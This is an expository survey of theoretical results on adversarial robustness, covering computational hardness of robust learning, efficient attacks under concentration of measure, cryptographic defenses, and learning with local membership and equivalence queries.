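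Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defenses. They acknowledge that their theorems concern the worst case and ignore how likely the chosen networks are to arise in practice. But they argue that real networks can also represent very complex functions, and that logical problems combining "there exists" and "for all" are much harder than NP-complete ones in practice as well as in theory. Their theorem on training involves no data distribution, however, so it doesn't rule out a learner that is robust on most inputs from a realistic distribution.

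The asymmetry can also be reversed, making attack harder than defense. Marro and Lombardi propose a defense that attacks every input it receives and refuses to answer if the attack succeeds. Suppose an adversary changes x into x′ and the network's output changes. Then x is a point near x′ with a different output, so the defense's attack on x′ will succeed and the classifier will refuse to answer. An adversary allowed larger changes than the defense checks for may evade it, but finding such a change is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, while the defense only has to run one attack per input.

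Even small or simple networks are hard to verify in the worst case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks with only four units per layer. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves that a verification problem is NP-complete for networks whose units output only two values.

Typical cases are much easier. Marro and Lombardi compared seven quick attacks with an exact solver on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The smallest adversarial change the attacks found was on average only 4% larger than the true minimum for handwritten digits, and 2% larger for CIFAR-10. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gave an exact verifier 45 seconds per query, and only about 1% of queries on these two datasets timed out. But verifying networks with more than a few million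 neurons remains a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

### An easy signal and a hard one

Learning a robust classifier can be computationally infeasible even when the learner has enough data and the classifier would be easy to run. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed such a task. Each input contains two signals that reveal its label. A small change to the input destroys the signal that is easy to find, and no efficient learner of the type they consider can find the one that survives.

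The construction starts with two distributions on the real line, each shaped like a row of narrow spikes. The spikes are in different places, but both distributions have the same average, variance and further moments as a normal distribution, up to some high order. In the pair plotted in the paper, the first 19 moments agree. The construction then uses a small number of hidden directions in d-dimensional space. Along each one, inputs with label 0 follow one spiky distribution and inputs with label 1 follow the other. In all the remaining directions, inputs with either label follow a normal distribution.

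A classifier given the hidden directions can use the positions of the spikes to tell the labels apart, and the gaps between the spikes make it robust. About d examples contain enough information to identify the directions. But without the directions, almost any average a learner computes is nearly the same for both labels.

At this stage, even ordinary learning is hard. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for one label and a small number ρ for the other, so a linear classifier can label clean data perfectly. An adversary whose budget is slightly larger than ρ can erase this difference, and the learner must then rely on the hidden directions.

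The proof covers only "statistical query" algorithms, which learn from averages of functions over the data, each accurate to within a set tolerance, rather than from individual examples. Standard methods such as logistic regression and gradient descent work this way. Any statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries for this problem, even if every answer is exponentially precise. The proof does not cover Gaussian elimination, which learns parities. Problems that involve solving linear equations of this sort were the only ones known at the time where an efficient algorithm could avoid such a bound. The result is also limited because the robust classifier tolerates only changes smaller than about √(log d), while a typical input has length about √d.

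Later the same year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. The task is to tell the generator's outputs from random strings, again with an extra bit that reveals the label on clean data.

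A robust classifier exists because the outputs are rare. Suppose the seeds have 50 bits and the outputs 100. There are at most 2⁵⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰ strings, and fewer than one random string in 5,500 is within eight flips of any output. A classifier that labels every string within four flips of an output as an output is therefore almost always right against an adversary with four flips. However, no efficient program can compute this classifier's answers, which is a different obstacle from being unable to learn it.

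The construction uses a generator with a trapdoor to get a robust classifier that is efficient but hard to learn. The generator is based on square roots modulo the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can recognize its outputs. The proof assumes that without the primes, no efficient algorithm can tell which numbers have such square roots.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) identifies a gap in this construction. The classifier can use the trapdoor to recognize an output but not to correct errors in it, so it has to test every string the adversary could have started from. This is efficient only if the number of bits the adversary can flip does not grow with the length of the string. Whether the trapdoor allows anything better is related to open questions in number theory.

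They fill the gap with an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message even if many of its bits are wrong. Their task uses a pseudorandom function F, which depends on a secret key and whose values look like coin flips to any efficient algorithm without the key. Each message is a random string x followed by the bit F(x) if the label is 0, or by the opposite bit if the label is 1. The input is the encoded message with the label added as one more bit.

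Once an adversary has erased the label bit, a learner has to predict F on a string that was not in its training data, and it can do no better than guess. A classifier with the key can decode the message, calculate F(x) and compare, even if the adversary flips an eighth of all the bits. This assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and almost all of cryptography depends on them.

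If F is replaced by a fixed function that is hard to predict on average, no efficient robust classifier exists, though a slow one does. This version needs no cryptographic assumption.

Attaching a label bit to the input is an obvious contrivance, and another of their tasks does without one. Inputs with label 0 are codewords of a random linear code, which are the solutions of a system of linear equations modulo 2. Inputs with label 1 are codewords with every bit flipped. On clean data, a learner can find the equations by Gaussian elimination and check whether a new input satisfies them. After a little random noise, about half of the equations fail for either label, and the learner has to decide which of the two sets the input is close to. This is infeasible if "learning parity with noise" is hard, but a classifier with a trapdoor can do it when on the order of √m of the input's m bits are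 flipped. The easy signal here is the structure of the data, and Degwekar and colleagues consider this task more natural than the others.

### Turning any hard learning problem into a robust one

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau and colleagues give a simpler proof that doesn't depend on a particular generator or code. They start with any class C that is learnable in the ordinary sense given enough data, but not by an efficient algorithm. They then convert it into a task that is easy to learn without an adversary but hard with one.

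Let the adversary's budget be k flips. The conversion repeats each bit of an input 2k + 1 times and then adds the correct label at the end. For example, suppose that k = 1, the input is 101 and the target c is x₁ ∧ x₃:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original input | 101 |
| Repeat each bit three times | 111 000 111 |
| Add the label c(101) = 1 | 111 000 111 1 |

The new target c′ ignores the last input bit, takes the majority in each block and applies c to the resulting bits. The new task has three properties.

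Ordinary learning is trivial because a classifier that outputs the last bit is always right on clean data. An adversary can defeat this classifier by flipping that bit.

With unlimited time, a learner needs no more examples for robust learning than for ordinary learning of C. It can shorten each block to one bit, drop the last bit, and learn c from the original examples. To classify a new input, it takes the majority in each block and then applies what it has learned. Since k flips can't change the majority among 2k + 1 equal bits, the robust risk equals the ordinary error on the original problem.

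**An efficient robust learner would also solve the original problem.** We convert labelled examples of the original problem as above and give them to the robust learner, which returns a classifier h′. To label a new input x, we repeat its bits as before, add a 0 at the end because we don't know c(x), and give the result to h′. For example, 101 becomes 111 000 111 0. This string is either the correct conversion of x or one flip away from it, so it lies in the perturbation ball around the correct conversion. If h′ is robust there, it outputs c(x). Our error on the original problem is therefore at most the robust risk of h′, and we have learned C efficiently, which we assumed to be impossible.

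The proof works for both definitions of robust risk, because c′ is constant throughout the ball around every converted input. It also works for learners that can ask for the labels of strings they choose, provided that C is hard for them to learn too. The proof requires the adversary to flip less than a 1/(2n) fraction of the bits, which is less than 0.5% when n = 100. Replacing repetition with an error-correcting code, as Degwekar and colleagues did, keeps the task hard for learners but robustly solvable even when the adversary can flip a constant fraction of the bits.

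One-way functions are enough to construct a suitable class C, so assuming that one exists is no stronger than the assumptions behind cryptography. Ideally the proof would assume only that NP-complete problems are hard, but Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, describe a 2008 result that blocks the standard ways of doing this for improper learners. They get around it by limiting the number of examples.

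In their main example, each function in the class belongs to a logical formula. An informative training example gives the formula and one bit of an encoded solution. A learner with unlimited time needs only a constant number of examples, because it can read off the formula and solve it. A polynomial-time learner can instead collect about n examples and read off the solution, but unless RP = NP, it cannot succeed with only a constant number. Gourdeau and colleagues' conversion turns each original example into exactly one new example, so the same trade-off holds for robust learning, and for some tasks extra data removes the computational obstacle.

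### Does computation explain adversarial examples?

Bubeck and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples "might be an unavoidable consequence of computational constraints". They consider four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. People recognize photographs despite small changes, which suggests that robust classifiers do exist. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about how the data arise, relatively few examples are enough to find a robust classifier whenever there is one. Their hard task shows that computation can be the obstacle.

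But in all of these tasks, the easy signal gives perfect accuracy on clean data, so ordinary training doesn't need to find the second one. That is enough to explain why it produces fragile classifiers, even if the second signal is easy to find. The hardness of the second signal only helps to explain why training designed for robustness fails.

Such training works much better on photographs than on the constructed tasks, where no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing under attack. Bubeck and colleagues reported in 2018 that the best defense on CIFAR-10 labelled fewer than 50% of attacked images correctly. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28%, and guessing among ten categories would give 10%. At least part of the weakness in 2018 therefore came from the methods or data of the time. Computational hardness may still explain some of the remaining gap,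 but nobody has proved this for a realistic distribution of images. Bubeck and colleagues call a hardness proof for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis. They consider it difficult because there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that hardness results over all distributions "do not replace the study of natural data distributions".

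Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that natural tasks are hard in this way. They prove that any task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn would yield a one-way function. Because learning is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell attacked inputs with label 0 from attacked inputs with label 1. Yet the two distributions are very different, because a robust classifier separates them. Cryptographers know how to build a one-way function from two such distributions if a program can generate samples from them. Under some further conditions, the task would even yield a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification gave rise to cryptography. They suggest, as an optimistic reading, that efficient robust learning is possible for natural tasks and that we haven't found the algorithm yet.

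The theorem that hard robust learning problems yield cryptographic tools applies only if a single efficient attack reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. If each classifier needed its own attack, robust learning could be hard without yielding such tools.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that every learnable classification task has either one attack that works against all defenders with much less computing power than the attacker, or one defense that holds against all attackers with much less than the defender. "Much less" means roughly the square root, so a party that can use a trillion operations would face opponents with fewer than a million. The attacker can send any inputs that the defender can't distinguish from natural ones, however far they are from the original data, so the theorem doesn't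 settle whether the same holds for small perturbations.

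## Adversaries limited to polynomial time

Both definitions of robust risk count every error within the adversary's reach, even if nobody could find it in a reasonable time. Cryptographers, by contrast, consider encryption schemes safe to use even though an attacker with unlimited time could break most of them by trying every key. Perhaps a classifier can also be safe because its errors are too hard to find.

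The impossibility proofs for dictators and long conjunctions still hold when the attacker is limited to polynomial time. The attacker only needs a string on which the two possible targets disagree, and can find one by flipping the second bit or turning a few zeros into ones. If the budget is a fixed number of flips, an efficient attacker can test every string within that budget. Computing power starts to matter when the budget grows with the input length, because there are then too many strings to test.

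### Most strings are close to an error

Suppose all strings of 10,000 bits are equally likely, and a classifier is wrong on the 1% of them with the most ones. The number of ones has an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, so these are the strings with at least 5,117 ones. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or more, and an adversary can turn any of them into a misclassified string by changing at most 117 zeros to ones. Up to 233 changes are enough for 99% of strings.

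This is an example of concentration of measure, the property that defines the normal Lévy families described earlier. Strings with unusually many ones are rare, but an ordinary string is only about √n bit flips away from them.

No error region of the same size is harder to reach than the set of strings with many ones. Harper proved in 1966 that Hamming balls expand the least among sets of a given size in the hypercube, and this set is a Hamming ball around the all-ones string. Other sets can be much easier to reach. For example, the strings that begin with seven ones make up 0.8% of the hypercube, and any string can be turned into one of them with at most seven bit flips.

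In 2018, Diochnos and colleagues used this theorem to derive a bound that holds for every target and every classifier on uniform data. If the ordinary error is 0.01 and n is large, about 1.17√n flips raise the exact-in-the-ball risk to 1/2, and 2.34√n flips raise it to 0.99. For small n, they prove a slightly weaker bound of 1.52√n flips for a risk of 1/2. Higher accuracy helps little, since about 2.4√n flips still raise the risk to 1/2 for a classifier that errs on one string in a million.

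This bound does not contradict the positive results for budgets of order log n. With a million bits, 1.17√n is 1,170 flips, while log n is about 20. The bound also applies only when the learned classifier has some error, so it doesn't cover a learner that finds a parity exactly.

### Finding the error efficiently

Harper's theorem shows that an error is nearby, but not where it is. There are about 10²⁷⁵ ways to flip 117 of 10,000 bits, too many to try. Flipping bits at random doesn't work even when the errors are the strings with many ones, because about half of the flips turn ones into zeros. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves that some simple attacks need exponentially many tests, including those that choose all their test strings in advance and those that test only strings within the budget.

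An efficient attack exists all the same. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, constructed one under these assumptions:

- The coordinates of the input are independent of each other (a product distribution). They need not be uniform, or even bits.
- The budget limits the number of coordinates that the attacker changes.
- An attack counts as successful under the exact-in-the-ball definition.
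- The attacker can draw random inputs and can ask for both the classifier's output and the correct label on any input, but need not know how the classifier works.

If the ordinary error is μ, the attacker can raise the risk to any ρ below 1 in polynomial time by changing an average of at most

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates. For a constant μ and ρ, this is of order √n.

The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and keeps track of p, the probability of ending in the error region if all later coordinates were redrawn at random. To estimate p, the attacker tries many random endings and counts the errors. At the start p equals μ, and at the end it is 0 or 1, because nothing random is left. At each coordinate, the attacker follows three rules, where τ is a small multiple of μ/√n:

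1. If some value would raise p by at least τ, use that value.
2. Otherwise, if the present value would lower p by at least τ, replace it with the best available value.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

Every change either raises p by at least τ or prevents a fall of that size. Since p cannot exceed 1, the average number of changes is at most about 1/τ. Each coordinate that the attacker leaves unchanged moves p by less than τ and does not lower it on average. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, these small movements rarely add up to a fall from μ to 0, so p usually ends at 1.

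In the example with 10,000 bits, an attacker who knew p exactly and aimed for a risk of 1/2 would set roughly the first 530 bits to 1 and then change very little. About half of those bits are 1 already, so the attack takes fewer than 300 flips on average. The general guarantee is far weaker, allowing 235√n changes for an ordinary error of 1% and a target risk of 1/2, which exceeds the number of bits unless n is above 55,000. The running time in the proof also grows as n¹².

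The guarantee fails once the ordinary error falls below about 1/√n, which ordinary learners can easily achieve. Etesami and colleagues solved this by measuring progress in p as a ratio. Their attacker changes a coordinate if this multiplies p by at least a fixed factor slightly above 1. An increase from 0.001 to 0.0011 may then justify a change, although the absolute gain is tiny. The attacker also replaces any value that would reduce p by more than the same factor, so p cannot drop to 0 in one step. If the attacker knew p exactly, the attack would always succeed, and their analysis gives an average of at most √(2n · ln(1/μ)) changes. A real attacker has to estimate p, which takes too many samples when p is extremely small. The polynomial-time version therefore stops in these cases, which are rare.

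For a million uniform bits, the results compare as follows:

| Ordinary error | Flips with which half of all inputs can reach an error | Average changes for a risk of 1/2 (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody) | Average changes for a risk of 1, if p is known (Etesami and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640 | 23,500 | 2,150 |
| 1% | 1,160 | 235,000 | 3,030 |
| 0.1% | 1,550 | no useful bound | 3,720 |

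An efficient attacker on product distributions needs only a constant factor more changes than one with unlimited computing power might. Etesami and colleagues also extend the attack to Gaussian data when the budget limits the sum of the changes to all coordinates.

### A classifier that only an unlimited attacker can fool

On other distributions, the attacker's computing power can make a large difference. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves this with digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that the sender of a message computes with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. No efficient algorithm can sign a new message without the secret key, but an attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature.

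The construction starts with any learning problem and any classifier h that small changes can fool. In the new problem, each input consists of an original input x, a signature of x, and the public key, which an error-correcting code protects against changes. Each input has its own key pair, and the secret key is not included. The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and rejects the input otherwise. An attack fails if the classifier rejects the altered input.

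An efficient attacker has no feasible way to cause a new misclassification. Changing x makes the signature invalid, and forging a new one is infeasible. Signing the altered x with a different secret key would require replacing the public key too, which takes more flips than the budget allows. Changing only the signature can't introduce a wrong label.

Suppose that the signature has 200 bits and the code can correct 10,000 errors. An efficient attacker with 10,000 flips can cause essentially no error beyond the classifier's ordinary error. An unlimited attacker can find an altered x that fools h, search for a valid signature, and write it into the input, using at most 200 more flips than fooling h alone takes. In general, the classifier withstands efficient attackers who flip a constant fraction of the key's n encoded bits, while an unlimited attacker may need only a power of log n flips.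 The proof requires very short signatures, so it assumes that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

Garg and colleagues also give a version in which the classifier must always answer. Each input contains n copies of a signature, and the correct label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is invalid. The classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker with unlimited computing power can make one copy valid in every input with label 0, which gives a risk of 1/2. An efficient attacker can't forge a signature and can't flip enough bits to spoil all n copies of a valid one.

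But this classifier is easy to fix. If it output 1 only when most of the copies were valid, it would withstand the unlimited attacker too. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their separation concerns particular classifiers, and that the same problem may have another classifier that nobody can fool. They get a stronger result by adding signatures to a task for which efficient learners cannot find a robust classifier. Unlimited attackers can then defeat any classifier an efficient learner produces, although some classifier for the task withstands all efficient attackers.

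Some assumption about computational hardness is unavoidable. For any given input, one can write a logical formula whose solutions are the successful attacks. If unlimited attackers do noticeably better than efficient ones, some of these formulas must have solutions that are infeasible to find. Garg and colleagues use this to prove that, when the data are easy to generate, such a gap implies that NP problems are hard even on average.

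### Independent coordinates and signed inputs

The attack on product distributions fails on signed inputs because a signature depends on x and the key. An attacker who changes x and redraws 200 signature bits at random has almost no chance of getting a valid signature. The estimate of p is therefore practically zero however the attacker changes x, so the attacker can't use it to find useful changes.

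Etesami and colleagues extend their attack to coordinates that depend on earlier ones, but only if the later coordinates are generated after the attacker has changed the earlier ones, as in a protocol where several parties send messages in turn. An evasion attacker starts from a finished input, and nobody will sign it again after the attacker changes it.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody use the exact-in-the-ball definition, while Garg and colleagues use the constant-in-the-ball one. In the version with n copies, an input with one valid copy and many invalid ones never occurs in the data, and its label should be 0 only because the original input had label 0.

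Signatures also require the data's supplier to cooperate. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered an input since its source signed it, which could be useful for photographs from a trusted camera. It would not stop a spammer, who can write a misleading message and then sign it. Ordinary photographs satisfy neither theorem's assumptions, since their neighboring pixels are strongly dependent and they carry no signature. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect image classifiers.

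### Detecting an attack or answering correctly

A defender can try to detect adversarial inputs or to answer them correctly. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) began a theoretical comparison of these two strategies. A later version, co-written with Struss, contains the theorem, described earlier, that every learnable classification task has either a universal attack or a universal defense against much weaker opponents.

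The proof of that theorem treats attack and defense as a game in which the defender scores by answering correctly or by flagging inputs that don't look natural. The value of the game determines which side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes small programs. Running the mixture takes more computing power than running any one of the programs, so the winner needs more computing power than its opponents. The guarantees are modest. For one choice of parameters, either the attack makes every weaker defender wrong on about 10% of inputs, or the defense keeps its error on an attacker's inputs to about 25%. The defense's error may be higher if it flags the attacker's inputs and natural inputs at rates that differ by as little as 0.005 percentage points.

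Limits on computing power can also favor the attacker. In a task that Gluch and colleagues construct, each input contains a public key, a bit y and an encryption of y, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. On natural data, a classifier can read off y. An attacker can replace the visible y with a random bit, which changes at most one bit of the input. No efficient defender can then detect the mismatch or predict the label better than by guessing, although a defender with unlimited time could decrypt the label.

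Gluch and colleagues prove that extra computation after seeing the input can help the defender in tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text. In their construction, each question has a level, and a valid answer is itself a question at a higher level. Reaching a level takes a certain number of computing steps that nobody can skip. An attacker can feed a fixed model its own answers until the questions reach a level that its training could not have prepared it for, where it must fail. The attacker then encrypts the question the model failed on, so the defender can't recognize it by its level. A defender who keeps computing after receiving the question can carry out the missing steps on the encrypted data. This takes roughly the square root of the computation used in training, while no fixed model with the same amount of training computation is safe.

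The proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools. The extra computation does not use the trained model at all, so it is only loosely comparable to a language model reasoning for longer before it answers. Gluch and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which longer reasoning often made models more robust, and later work in which it could make them less robust if the attacker saw the reasoning. For evasion attacks on classifiers, they cite a 2022 evaluation of defenses that adapt to each input at test time. None of the defenses tested did better than fixed defenses, and all of them increased the computation needed to run the classifier.

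## Learners that may ask about points near their data

Instead of weakening the adversary, we can strengthen the learner. So far it has had to rely on random examples, while practitioners also use inputs of their own making. In data augmentation, they alter training examples slightly, for instance by rotating photographs, and add the results to the training set. In adversarial training, they look for altered examples that fool the current classifier and train on those. Gourdeau and colleagues study what a learner gains from two kinds of question about points near its training examples, again under exact-in-the-ball risk:

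- A λ-local membership query asks for the correct label of one chosen string within λ flips of a training example.
- A λ-local equivalence query asks whether a hypothesis h agrees with the target c on every string within λ flips of a training example. If it doesn't, the reply includes a counterexample, which is a string in that ball on which h and c differ.

Theorists call the source of the answers an oracle. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade introduced local membership queries in 2013. In Baum and Lang's experiment with handwritten characters, the learner asked about meaningless inputs, which is less likely when queries stay close to real data. Gourdeau and her co-authors introduced local equivalence queries. When the query radius λ equals the adversary's budget ρ, the learner is in effect asking whether any attack on a given example would succeed.

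### Asking for one label at a time

Membership queries make some problems easy that are impossible with random examples alone. No algorithm can robustly learn parities under every distribution from random examples, even against an adversary that flips a single bit. A learner that can also query points at distance 1 from its data needs only one labelled example. It flips each of the n bits in turn and queries the label, which changes exactly when the bit belongs to the parity. After these n queries, the learner knows the target, so no adversary can make it misclassify a point.

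Membership queries help much less for conjunctions. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) membership queries are not enough to learn conjunctions robustly against an adversary with budget ρ, even when all strings are equally likely. This holds for every query radius λ and every ρ from 2 to n/4.

The proof uses conjunctions that may contain negated variables. We fix two disjoint sets of 2ρ variables each. Each set yields 2^(2ρ) conjunctions that use all its variables, because each variable can appear either plain or negated. Taking one conjunction from each set gives 2^(4ρ) pairs. We pick a pair at random, then pick one of its two conjunctions as the target.

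Any given string satisfies exactly one conjunction from each set. If the string turns out to have label 0, it therefore rules out fewer than 2 · 2^(2ρ) pairs, whether it came from the sample or from a query. All the examples and queries together rule out at most a fraction

(2^ρ + 2^(ρ−1)) · 2 · 2^(2ρ) / 2^(4ρ) = 3/2^ρ

of the pairs. This is 3/4 when ρ = 2 and less than 5% when ρ = 6. If the chosen pair is one of those that remain, the learner has seen only zeros and can't tell which member is the target. The two members have a robust risk of at least 15/32 against each other, and the triangle inequality does the rest.

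The count gives a stronger result than the theorem. For ρ = 6, any 1,024 examples and queries rule out at most half the pairs, which leaves an expected robust risk of at least 0.21. That is too high for a learner guaranteed to reach a risk of 0.1 with 90% confidence. In general, the learner needs on the order of 4^ρ examples and queries in total.

The radius λ doesn't matter because each query tests only one string, wherever that string lies. The robustness threshold for conjunctions under the uniform distribution therefore stays at log n, and the thresholds for decision lists and halfspaces can't be higher.

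The argument doesn't cover monotone conjunctions, since each set of variables yields only one of them. They are easy to learn if the learner can query far from its data, because the all-ones string always has label 1 and the learner can flip its bits one at a time, as Lowd and Meek pointed out. A random string is about n/2 flips from all ones, so a query radius slightly above n/2 is enough. Gourdeau leaves open whether local membership queries can avoid the exponential dependence on ρ for monotone conjunctions, and the answer is not obvious for short-range queries.

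Membership queries can also reduce computing time. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade showed that a learner that can query points within distance O(log n) of its training examples can learn polynomial-size decision trees in polynomial time when the input bits are independent. Gourdeau suggests combining this result with her theorem that a small enough ordinary error between two trees implies a small robust risk. This requires a learner that outputs a tree.

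### Why single labels can't replace a search

A singleton is a function that outputs 1 on exactly one string. Suppose the data consist only of the all-zero string of n = 100 bits, and the adversary can flip ten bits. If the string on which the target outputs 1 lies in the perturbation ball, the learner has to find it among about 19 trillion candidates. A membership query checks one candidate, while an equivalence query with the constant function 0 as the hypothesis checks them all and returns the string.

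Gourdeau proves a general separation between membership queries and equivalence queries. If the adversary's budget grows with n, however slowly, the ball around an input contains more than polynomially many strings, and no learner with a polynomial number of membership queries can robustly learn singletons under every distribution. A learner with equivalence queries at radius ρ can do so by proposing the constant 0 at each training example in turn. It either gets the special string as a counterexample or gets no counterexample, in which case the constant 0 is good enough.

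This gap does not exist in ordinary learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* explains that an algorithm that learns exactly from membership and equivalence queries can be converted into a PAC learner that uses membership queries and random examples. Random examples can replace the equivalence queries because a hypothesis that is right on enough of them probably has a small ordinary error. But a hypothesis that is right on a random example may still be wrong elsewhere in the ball around that example.

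If the budget is a fixed number of flips, the learner can query the whole ball in polynomial time.

### One flip short

If the radius λ of the equivalence queries is smaller than the adversary's perturbation budget ρ, even by one, no algorithm can robustly learn monotone conjunctions under every distribution, however many examples and queries it uses.

In the proof, the target is either the conjunction of the first ρ variables or the conjunction of the first ρ + 1, and the data consist only of the zero string. For ρ = 3, the candidates are x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ and x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄. Both output 0 on every string with at most two ones, so an oracle with radius 2 gives the same answers for either target. An adversary that flips three bits can reach 11100…0, which the first conjunction labels 1 and the second labels 0. Each conjunction therefore has a robust risk of 1 when the other is the target, and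 the learner's expected robust risk is at least 1/2 for one of the two targets.

The same argument applies to any class with two functions that agree throughout some ball of radius λ but disagree elsewhere. If we move the center of the ball towards a point of disagreement, one flip at a time, eventually such a point lies just outside the ball, at distance λ + 1. The argument does not apply to parities because two different parities always disagree within one flip of every string.

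A radius λ larger than ρ still allows robust learning, but it can take more queries, since the oracle may choose a less informative counterexample. Suppose the target copies one of 1,024 bits, the only data point is the zero string, and ρ = 1. With λ = 1, the learner proposes the constant 0, and the counterexample must be the string whose only 1 is the target bit, so one query identifies the target. With λ = 1,024, the oracle can always pick a counterexample that leaves at least half of the remaining candidates, so the learner needs at least ten queries.

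### Learning from mistakes

When λ = ρ, the learner can keep correcting its hypothesis until it has no robust errors on the training sample. This is always possible in principle, because the target has no robust errors under the exact definition. To find how many corrections this takes, Gourdeau and colleagues use results from online learning, which has no data distribution. An online learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label and then sees the correct one. An adversary may choose the inputs, provided that some function in the class fits all the labels so far. The learner's mistake bound M is the largest number of wrong predictions it can make.

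The simplest general method is the halving algorithm, which predicts by majority vote among all functions in a class C that fit the labels so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of these functions, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|C| mistakes. On 100 bits, this bound is 7 for dictators, 100 for monotone conjunctions or parities, and fewer than 10,000 for halfspaces, since there are fewer than 2^(n²) halfspaces on n bits.

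The exact limit for a class is its Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s. It is the greatest depth of a complete binary tree of inputs in which every sequence of labels from top to bottom fits some function in the class. For the four dictators on four bits, an adversary can present 1100 and then 1010. Any two labels for these strings fit exactly one dictator, so the adversary can contradict both of the learner's predictions. This tree has depth 2, and no deeper tree exists because there are only four functions.

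The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension and at most log₂|C|, but it can be far from either bound. Singletons have Littlestone dimension 1, however many there are, because a learner that predicts 0 until its first mistake then knows the target. Threshold functions on the real line have VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension.

Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension. For each input, it splits the remaining functions by the label they give and predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. If the remaining functions have dimension d, the two groups can't both have dimension d, because placing the input above their two trees would create a tree of depth d + 1. A mistake leaves the learner with the group whose dimension is no larger than the other's, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least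 one.

We can turn an online learner into a robust one by going through the m training examples and making an equivalence query at each. When a query returns a counterexample, we give it to the online learner as a mistake and continue with the updated hypothesis. Examples that passed before may fail after the update, so we stop only when all m have passed in a row. If the learner's mistake bound is M, there are at most M counterexamples, each preceded by fewer than m successful queries in a row. The final pass takes m more queries, so the total is at most m(M + 1).

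For a learner that always outputs a function from C, the counting argument for ordinary learning also works for robust risk, so

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough. Gourdeau also applies this count to the standard optimal algorithm, which can output functions outside C. A leave-one-out argument closes the gap. Suppose we run the procedure on m + 1 examples, and the oracle's reply depends only on the hypothesis and the example. At most M examples ever produce a counterexample. Leaving out any of the others changes nothing, and the final hypothesis is right throughout the ball around the one we left out. The expected robust risk after training on m examples is therefore at most M/(m + 1).

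For dictators on 100 bits, a learner can reduce the expected robust risk to 1% with 699 examples and fewer than 5,600 queries, whatever the data distribution and the adversary's budget. No number of random examples alone can guarantee this. With unlimited computing time, the halving algorithm gives similar guarantees for conjunctions, parities, k-decision lists and halfspaces on bit strings, using a polynomial number of examples and queries.

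### Conjunctions with few queries

The halving algorithm is too slow for large classes, but the elimination algorithm can learn conjunctions online. It starts with all 2n literals and, after each counterexample, deletes the literals that are false on it. The correct label of a counterexample is always 1.

We now run the monotone version on the four examples we used for ordinary learning, in a different order. The target is x₁ ∧ x₃, and the adversary and the oracle both have radius 1.

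| Example | Hypothesis | Reply | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅ | counterexample 11101 | x₄ |
| 01101 | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ | agree | none |
| 11011 | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ | agree | none |
| 11110 | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ | counterexample 11110 | x₅ |
| 11110 | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ | counterexample 10110 | x₂ |
| 11110 | x₁ ∧ x₃ | agree | none |
| 10111 | x₁ ∧ x₃ | agree | none |

Without queries, the learner kept the superfluous variable x₄ in its hypothesis after seeing these examples. With queries, it removes x₄ first. The removal comes from an example that taught the ordinary algorithm nothing because its label is 0, but that has a neighbor with label 1.

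The learner never has to recheck an example that has passed. Deleting literals can only change outputs from 0 to 1, and the hypothesis never outputs 1 where the target outputs 0, so once it agrees with the target throughout a ball, later deletions leave it correct there. Each query either confirms that an example passes or leads the learner to delete at least one literal, so m examples take at most m + 2n queries, or m + n for monotone conjunctions, which start with only n literals.

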